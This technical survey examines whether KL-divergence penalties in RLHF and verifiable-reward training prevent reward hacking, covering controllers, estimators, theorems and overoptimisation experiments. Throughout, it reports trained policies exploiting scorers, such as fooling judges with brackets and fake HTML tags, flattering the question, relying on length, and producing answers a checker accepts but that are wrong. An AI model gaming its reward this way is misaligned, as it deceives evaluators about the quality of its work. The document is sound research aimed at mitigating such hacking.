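The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold the KL near a target applies this rule at each step:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_new = β × (1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, β rises by 1% in one step. At 15 nats it rises by 2%, the most allowed per step, and at that rate β takes about 35 steps to double. The limit prevents one noisy measurement from changing the penalty abruptly.

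The controller uses the value of the KL divergence, not its gradient, so k3's accuracy is an advantage. A program can measure the divergence with k3 and penalise it with k1 in the reward.

If the controller settles on a value of β and training reaches the optimum, the result is π\* for that β. In the four-response example, a target of 1.30 nats leads to β = 0.1 and 5% gibberish, and a target of 7.88 nats leads to β = 0.05 and 88% gibberish. If every reward were doubled, the controller would double β and the optimum would stay the same. The developer therefore has to decide how much divergence is safe, instead of guessing a β that suits the scale of the rewards.

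*Pixelis* (2026) describes a more elaborate controller, which also responds to accumulated past errors and to how fast the error is changing. It targets 0.15 nats per token and is meant to keep the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20. A per-token target lets the total grow with length, so a response of 1,000 tokens could diverge by 150 nats, whereas Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for 24 tokens.

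*EXPO* (2026) multiplies β by a bounded function of the model's accuracy on the current batch, rather than aiming for a particular KL value. The trade-off between reward and divergence changes as the model improves, so no single β describes the whole run.

### The written objective and the actual one

Training programs that all document their objective as E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) can train towards different policies, depending on which KL estimator they use and whether they put it in the reward or the loss. In the four-response example at β = 0.5, with each response treated as one action, putting k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss gives an optimum where the gibberish response D has probability 0.0005. Putting k3 in the loss gives the forward-KL optimum, where D has probability 0.35. With k1 in the loss, there is effectively no penalty, so the optimal policy always produces D.

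With k3 in the reward, the objective has no optimum. Training then follows the gradient of the reward minus β times the reverse KL plus β times the forward KL. The forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of a response that the reference model can produce approaches zero, so the policy can always improve its score by making such a response rarer. This fits the collapses that Shah and colleagues observed, although their models chose many tokens in sequence.

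Tang and Munos tested k3 in the loss on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs and random rewards. As they used more samples per update, the policy came steadily closer to the forward-KL optimum but stopped getting closer to π\*.

The difference would not show up in the usual training logs. A program with k3 in the loss can plot an accurate reverse KL throughout the run while its updates reduce something else. To tell whether the formula for π\* applies to a particular model, one needs to know the value of β, which KL estimate the developers used, and where they put it.

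## Does the penalty protect against a flawed reward? What can be proved

The usual case for the KL penalty as a safeguard runs as follows:

1. The proxy reward is accurate on the kind of text the reference model writes.
2. The penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference model.
3. So when training raises the proxy reward, the true reward rises too.

The four-response example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. The proxy reward is wrong only about D, the one-in-10,000 gibberish response. Yet at β = 0.05, the optimum is 7.88 nats from the reference model and has a true reward of 0.12, down from 0.65. The proxy is accurate on average over the reference model's responses, but the conclusion requires it to be accurate on the policy's responses, which can be very different even when the policy is only a few nats away. The theory concerns the additional conditions under which the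 argument would work.

### Rare, extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) Their results depend on how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

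A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and one with P(X > x) = x⁻² is heavy-tailed.

Their first theorem shows that if the reward X is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, other distributions can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference at the same time. The proof moves a little probability to rewards above a high threshold t. Moving a probability of about c/t raises the average by about c, and the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(X > t)). Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

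Take P(X > t) = t⁻² for t above 1. Values above a threshold then average twice the threshold.

| Threshold | Chance under the reference | New chance | Added to the average | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | about 20 | 0.0105 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | about 20 | 0.00015 |

When the error has a heavy tail, more extreme errors can raise the average by the same amount with less KL divergence, because they need to occur less often. With the light tail P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ, making the errors more extreme doesn't reduce the divergence. Raising the chance of exceeding 10⁴ to 10⁻³ adds about 10 to the average and requires about 10 nats of KL divergence, and so does raising the chance of exceeding 10⁶ to 10⁻⁵.

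Another theorem extends the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can get an enormous proxy reward while almost all of its responses follow the same distribution as the reference model's. Its true reward is then about the same as before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, which is a little strong, since a policy that hasn't improved has not necessarily become terrible.

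The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising sum Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses. For a heavy-tailed reward that average is infinite, so the objective has no maximum at any β.

Changing the optimisation method doesn't necessarily help. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only the reference model's responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. In most of their simulations with heavy-tailed errors, picking the best of N samples improved true quality at first, then began to reduce it at around N = 100 to 1,000.

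The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow during training, possibly along with true quality. They produced the failure deliberately by training a small model, Pythia 1B, on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted β automatically to steer the KL towards a target of 0.5, but the proxy reward still passed 10⁹ and the text filled up with "the".

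Clipping the reward would have prevented this, because a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. A checker that returns 1 or 0 is safe from catastrophic Goodhart for the same reason. Any reward for responses of limited length is also bounded, since there are finitely many such responses, but the theorem still describes what happens if the errors follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Clipping has a drawback when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its reward left them out.

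### Light tails are not enough

With a light-tailed reward, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average reward. Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have light tails. When they used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked roughly normal. The scores that a smaller reward model gave to 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify.

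Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.2377, against an average they give as 0.3329, and its log-probability under the language model was −1,339.70. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge by 0.01 × (1,339.70 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats. They report a reward gain of 0.02571, but 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) is 0.01905. Their figure would be correct if the average were −0.3329, so they probably dropped a minus sign. Either gain is tiny for that much divergence. With the same divergence, a policy could always give a response that ranks in the top one in 630,000 of the reference model's responses by reward.

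Catastrophic Goodhart therefore looks unlikely with these reward models, at least as far as this search could reach, but light tails alone don't make the penalty safe. Under the favourable theorem, the true reward grows without limit as β falls towards zero if it has no upper bound, both it and the error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. Independence matters because the optimum multiplies each response's probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the true reward rises as if there were no error.

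Under weaker assumptions, selecting for higher scores can stop improving quality. Suppose true quality V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is V plus an error. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise it is zero. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But a score of 10 is much more likely to come from a response with V near 1 and an error near 9 than from one with V = 10, so nearly all the top scores belong to mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues state that average true quality tends to 0 as one selects for higher scores. The calculation instead gives a limit of 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need slightly smaller errors to reach a given high score, but average quality still stops improving.

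The four-response example has the same problem. Its rewards are bounded, so it has no heavy tail, but its only large error is on the only worthless response. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence between error and quality explains why true quality has fallen under continued optimisation in experiments, even though reward models look light-tailed.

### A stronger penalty on rare responses

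Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the first premise precise in a different way. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the behaviour of a base policy, which for language models is the reference model. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy.

Their theorem uses the chi-squared divergence:

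χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − 1

The average runs over the policy's responses. If σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference model, then

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy reward) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

The proof writes the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder. Under the reference model, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². The square root in the formula is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on how far a change of policy can move the remainder's average.

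In the four-response example, the correlation is 0.998. Applying the theorem to the optimal policies under the KL penalty gives:

| β | KL (nats) | χ² | Change in proxy reward | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 23.5 | +0.366 | at least +0.294 | +0.296 |
| 0.05 | 7.88 | 7,746 | +0.790 | at least −0.531 | −0.530 |

The bound is almost exact here. Between the rows, the KL divergence grows about sixfold while the chi-squared divergence grows about 330-fold, because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio and chi-squared depends on the ratio itself.

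But a developer has to know r to use the bound. Suppose they estimate it by having people check 1,000 of the reference model's responses. There is a 90% chance that D is not among them. If it is not, the proxy and the true reward agree on every response checked, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the formula implies that no penalty is needed. The theorem is correct, but the bound depends on rare errors that a sample of ordinary size is likely to miss.

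Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c) / β)

where r(y) is again the proxy reward and c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier grows in proportion to the reward, while under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. This makes a large difference to D:

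| β | D's share, KL penalty | D's share, chi-squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0008 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | almost 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | almost 1 | 0.05 |

A fairer comparison uses the best β for each penalty, which gives a true reward of about 0.96 with KL and 0.999 with chi-squared. Keeping D out with KL requires leaving in some of the mediocre B, while chi-squared can remove B completely and still keep D below one in a thousand.

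However, the penalty limits rare responses whether or not they deserve their reward. If D deserved its score of 1.5, the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1 would still limit it to 0.08% of responses.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. On this measure, the reference model scored 16.37, and the trained models scored 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. Using a penalty mattered far more than which one was used, since the gap between the two is small compared with the variation between KL runs.

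For agents that act over many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that changes each dose only slightly can still drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising the KL between the trained and base policies' choices of dose left the true reward no better than the base policy's. Penalising the chi-squared divergence between the situations and doses that occurred under each policy raised it by about a third. Laidlaw and colleagues treat a single chatbot response as one action, which removes this distinction, but they expect it to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

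### What a fixed set of comparisons can support

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) arrives at the same divergence, χ², from a different problem. A developer has only a fixed set of human comparisons between responses from the reference model. A reward fitted to them will be accurate on responses the reference model often writes but could be arbitrarily wrong on others. The paper shows that the reward's average error on a new policy's responses is at most roughly its error on the reference model's responses times √(1 + χ²).

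Huang and colleagues' algorithm modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the KL optimum, treating β log(π/π_ref) as the reward, and adjusts the policy until preferred responses score higher. The new algorithm replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. This one-line change adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β), while the new optimum can multiply it by only about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

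The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy. With a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of the other policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the average of π/π_ref over the other policy's responses. If the other policy always gives the same response, and that response has reference probability p, then C is 1/p. For "always A" in the four-response example, C is 5. For a policy that always gives a one-in-10,000 response, C is 10,000, so the same guarantee takes 2,000 times as many comparisons. The trained policy is therefore provably about as good as any policy the data covers well, but the bound is weak for a better policy whose responses are rare in the data.

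The full bound includes a term βC, the reward the policy gives up by staying close to the reference model. Raising β reduces the damage from errors in the fitted reward but increases this term, and the ideal β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that people's choices follow the usual preference formula. Its constant includes e^(2R), so the number of comparisons needed grows like e^(4R). The result is therefore more useful for understanding how the requirements scale than for deciding how much data a real project needs.

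Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four actions. A safe action has reference probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare actions each have probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth has reward 0 and takes the remaining probability. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare action appears in the data. The comparisons then can't distinguish the two, so suppose the fitted reward swaps their values. At β = 0.032, the KL optimum puts more than 99.9% of its probability on the rare action whose true reward is 0. With the combined penalty, that action gets about 0.8%, and almost all the rest goes to the safe action.

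A larger KL coefficient would also do reasonably well in this case. At β = 0.145, the average true reward is 0.47, compared with 0.50 for always choosing the safe action. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that in some cases no KL coefficient works.

One can also lower the reward where it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that an ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no indication of how reliable it is. They suggest using several reward models, or one that outputs a distribution, and subtracting σ²/(2β) from the average score, where σ² is the variance of the predictions. This assumes roughly normal uncertainty, and they warn that a more general estimate is unstable with heavy tails. If the predictions for D averaged 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, D's reward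 at β = 0.1 would drop to 0.7, below the 1.0 of the correct answers. This doesn't help if all the models overrate D by about the same amount, because the variance is then small and D keeps its high score.

### Staying close to an imitator

So far we have assumed that the reference model can be trusted. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) question this assumption in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. The penalty is supposed to stop the policy from doing things that a trusted person wouldn't do. But it only keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is a prediction of what people do, learned from a limited number of examples. A policy can stay close to that prediction and still do things that a trusted person wouldn't do.

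A good predictor assigns some probability to any action its data don't rule out. Suppose a person would take a harmful action once in 10¹² occasions, and an imitator trained on too few examples to show that the action is so rare assigns it a probability of 10⁻⁴. A policy that always takes the action then has a KL divergence of 27.6 nats from the person but only 9.2 from the imitator.

The gap can be much bigger for long sequences of actions, because an imitator updates its predictions as the sequence goes on. Suppose an imitator gives a weight of 10⁻⁴ to the hypothesis that the person will, from now on, follow some simple rule, such as answering every question with silence. A policy that follows the rule has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most log(10⁴) = 9.2 nats, even over 1,000 steps. After the first few steps, the imitator gives a high probability to the rule continuing,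 so each further step adds almost nothing. The total would be 693 nats if the policy were compared with a fixed model that gave each of those actions a probability of 1/2.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. Once something unprecedented has happened, some policy earns close to the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the imitator that is limited mainly by the length of the shortest description of the reward and the event. New situations keep arising in any long deployment, and the examples give little evidence of what the person would do in them.

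How far this applies to real language models depends on how closely they resemble the ideal imitator and how capable the optimiser is. Cohen and colleagues accept that systems at the time were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theorem describes it. The argument still undermines the common reassurance that lowering the KL target will fix the problem, because a lower target doesn't help much if the bad behaviour is already fairly plausible under the imitator.

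Their proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns to it. It assigns the leftover probability to asking a person for help. They summarise the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In the example, the harmful action would incur a very large penalty if even one plausible hypothesis made it extremely unlikely. The proposal is theoretical, and the system would have to ask for help often at first.

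### Distance and direction

When a program checks answers, the relevant error is that it accepts a wrong answer, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call such answers hacks and ask what a KL penalty guarantees about them. They assume exact gradient ascent and a checker that accepts every correct response.

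If training starts from the reference model, the KL divergence cannot exceed the rise in the acceptance rate divided by β. This limits hacks, because by Pinsker's inequality their probability can differ from their probability under the reference model by at most √(KL/2).

With an initial acceptance rate of 60%, the KL divergence is at most 0.4/β. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that hacks rise by no more than 10 percentage points if the divergence is at most 0.02 nats, which requires a β of at least 20. At β = 0.001, the limit is 400 nats, which guarantees nothing. The inequality applies to every set of responses, including the correct ones, so a penalty strong enough to guarantee the 10-point limit on hacks also keeps correct answers from rising by more than 10 points.

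The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues prove this by swapping labels. If every correct response the checker accepts were a hack, and every hack it accepts were correct, the rewards, the reference model, the penalty and every update would stay the same. An update that reduces hacks under the original labels therefore reduces correct answers under the swapped ones. So no method that uses only the checker's output and the probabilities from the policy and reference model can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, however much training data it records. Such a method can still succeed on a particular task, and outside knowledge about what correct answers look like can rule out one of the labellings.

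The formula for π\* gives a more favourable result for the optimum itself. All accepted responses to a prompt have the same reward, so the KL optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, which is never below 1. If 30% of the reference model's accepted responses are hacks, 30% of the optimum's are too, and correct answers are at least as common as before. Without the penalty, a policy that produces only hacks is also optimal. The penalty's guarantee holds only for a policy that reaches the optimum. During training, the probabilities of all responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that favours accepted answers in general can favour hacks more than correct answers.

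Moya and colleagues give an extreme example of this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the earlier ones. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They then repeated the training with a correction based on audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

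## Does the penalty stop reward hacking? The experiments

To measure how often a penalised policy exploits its reward, researchers need a second score, not used in training, to stand for the true reward. Some use human judgments, some use a larger reward model, and some use a program that checks outputs against known answers. A policy can exploit some of these scores more easily than others, which affects what each experiment can show.

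### Summaries optimised too far

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarisation policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, the reward model predicted more improvement, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. All the policies were trained with a KL penalty, so a weak penalty is not enough to stop reward hacking.

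Human comparisons are too expensive to repeat at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score is the true reward by definition, so they could measure the true reward exactly without paying for human comparisons, but the design cannot reveal flaws in the gold model.

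They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d = √KL, these curves fit the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-n: d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. With both methods, gold reward rises and then falls, peaking at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold that far, gold reward returns to its starting value at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 (5.9 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

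Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy rose less than that of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same KL.

### A penalty that worked like stopping early

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues kept the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each and varied β. At any KL, a penalised policy had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one, but its gold reward was not measurably higher. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it.

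The theory predicts the higher proxy reward. No policy with the same KL as π\* can have a higher proxy reward, because it would score higher than π\* on the penalised objective, which π\* maximises. The penalty therefore discourages changes that increase the KL without raising the proxy reward, but nothing in the objective favours changes that raise the gold reward.

Stopping early can still protect a policy by keeping it from going past the peak. But a developer needs to know roughly where the peak is to choose the right β, just as they do to stop at the right time. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so even the runs with β = 0 drifted more slowly than they otherwise would have.

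*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to DPO and similar methods. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fits about as well. Policies trained with these methods over-optimise even though DPO's loss has a built-in KL penalty.

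### How much divergence the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the KL limit should depend on the number of human comparisons, M. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within K nats can then gain at most

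σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K term in this formula explains the square root in the earlier curves. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by s standard deviations requires a KL divergence of s²/2 nats, so K nats allow an increase of at most √(2K) standard deviations. The other term reflects the limits of the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those.

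With pM = 1,000, the data stop helping at 7.6 nats, where the gain is at most 3.9σ. A thousand times as much data raises these figures to 14.5 nats and 5.4σ. Each tenfold increase in data therefore raises the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. The independence assumption is unrealistic, because a real reward model can learn about one response from similar ones. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A PPO run therefore can't use 7.6 nats as a target, but the slow growth with data is a useful warning.

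### Judges that the penalty did not protect

Developers now often use a language model, called a judge, as the scorer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the gold-and-proxy design with a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its 0-to-9 scores without writing out reasoning. Most policies trained against these smaller judges eventually received the top score of 9 from them, while their gold scores rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score.

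They then tested the KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge and one starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B. They compared weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty. Every policy exploited the judge in a similar way, so penalty weights in this range did not prevent the hacking.

Their training objective puts the KL penalty in the loss. If they used the k3 estimator there, as GRPO usually does, the same penalty weights with a correct gradient might have kept the policy closer to the reference model.

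### Cases where the penalty helped

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the KL penalty with no penalty and with their own method, gradient regularisation. They trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions from AlpacaFarm and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The true reward was the share of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer for AlpacaFarm, and the share of correct answers for GSM8K.

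| Task and training reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
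| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rule-based checker | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based checker | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty made the biggest difference when the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with a judge, a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%. For the smaller model, the penalty's advantage was about as large as the variation between unpenalised runs.

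On AlpacaFarm, the penalty added 4 to 9 percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues stopped these runs early based on their win rate during training, both with and without a penalty. The penalty therefore improved results beyond what early stopping achieved, which it did not do in Gao and colleagues' experiment. In Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison of penalties, using one also worked better than using none.

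With the rule-based checker, there was no judge to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. The penalty limited useful learning and prevented little exploitation.

Gradient regularisation, which uses no reference model, did best in every row of the table. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective, which steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly. The idea is that a proxy's mistakes tend to be narrow peaks, whereas the true reward varies smoothly. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions with normally distributed noise, a setting quite different from choosing words. They also warn that the method could settle on a mistake that covers a broad, flat region.

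### The same optimum by a different route

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If every stage reached its optimum, the first would produce a policy proportional to π_ref e^(r/β), and each later stage would multiply it by another e^(r/β). After i stages, the policy would be proportional to π_ref e^(ir/β), which is the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/i.

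Resets gave quite different results from a weaker penalty. With an 8-billion-parameter gold model, Pythia 1B's summaries of Reddit posts had a win rate against human summaries of 62.2% under a fixed KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. No fixed β matched the result with resets. Resets also helped two of the other three models and made almost no difference to the third. Ackermann and colleagues think that continuing to train after the reward levels off, before each reset, moves the policy into flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate. Whatever the cause, the formula for π\* does not predict how much reward hacking will occur in a real run.

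Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the KL penalty but give less weight to responses whose rewards look unreliable. For each response, their method, SignCert-PO, computes

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A is the response's reward minus its group's average, h is the list of internal features from which the reward model computes that reward, and h̄ is the group's average of those features. Δ is the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move the response's reward to the other side of the average, reversing whether training encourages or discourages the response. The method multiplies the response's update by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is.

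Suppose ε is 0.04 and two responses both score 0.5 above average. If the first is at distance 10 from the average features, its Δ is 0.05 and its weight is 0.2. If the second is at distance 2, its Δ is 0.25 and its weight is 0.84. An unusual response must therefore score further above average to have the same influence. The KL penalty also discourages unusual responses, but it measures how unusual they are by the reference model's probabilities, whereas SignCert-PO uses the reward model's features.

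Ono and colleagues compared the methods at β = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, again with Pythia 1B, Reddit summaries and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, so the new method still needed a stronger KL penalty than that. At 0.01, the win rate was 21.0% with the penalty alone and 60.0% with SignCert-PO added, compared with 15.7% before reinforcement learning. With the penalty alone, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. Even at that peak, it was lower than SignCert-PO's gold reward at the end of training.

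A KL penalty might still have done better, since Ackermann and colleagues got 62.2% from a KL penalty alone with the same base model, task and gold model. Both teams tuned their settings, so the difference probably comes from other details, such as the amount of preference data or the length of training. The difference is about as large as the gap between SignCert-PO and its baseline, so it is hard to draw general conclusions from any one comparison with a KL penalty.

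### When staying close preserves mistakes

A penalty can also undo an improvement that training would have made without the penalty. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows this in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A network with about 100,000 parameters answers 64 multiplication problems, choosing from 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepts the right answer and one wrong string, while the true reward counts only the right answer. Before reinforcement learning, the network was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers to an average problem were wrong.

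In one version, the checker accepted each wrong string on only one problem. Training without a penalty cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong to about 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.8%. Because the same parameters produce the answers to all 64 problems, training on the 63 problems where a wrong string earned no reward also made it less likely on the one where it did.

A KL penalty with β = 0.3 removed this benefit. The wrong share returned to its starting level, and accuracy was 82.1%. This fits the formula for π\*, which preserves the reference model's mix of accepted answers. With that mix, a network that gave only accepted answers would be right about 87% of the time. The other 5 points are probably lost to rejected answers, which training does not fully remove when the penalty is this strong.

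If the checker instead accepts the same wrong string on every problem, no problem lowers that string's probability. At the learning rate used in the main comparison, the average wrong share changed little, but at three times that rate it rose by 60 percentage points. At the higher rate, holding the policy to the reference model's mix would be better. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the original mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

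The learning rate matters in the first version too, since at the two highest rates the network learned to exploit even the strings accepted on only one problem. It is unclear how far the result applies to large models, because the researchers included the wrong answers in the network's earlier training and every response was only two digits long.

### Fluent text can still exploit the scorer

The KL penalty is much better at keeping text grammatical than at keeping a policy faithful to its task. Suppose a judge overrates responses that praise the user's question, and the reference model writes such praise in one response out of 20. A policy that always praises the question, but otherwise writes like the reference model, has a KL of log 20 = 3.0 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, so always praising the question raises the penalized reward if the judge adds more than about 0.32 for praise.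 A policy that always writes the same 50 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference model, has a KL of 345 nats and a penalty of 34.5.

A penalty that rules out the gibberish may therefore hardly affect the praise. Gao and colleagues point out that very small, well-aimed changes can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. Length is one simple feature that policies exploit in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that policies with smaller KL budgets relied on length more. Correcting for length during training did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers were also fluent and trained with a KL penalty, but they copied whole sentences from the source.

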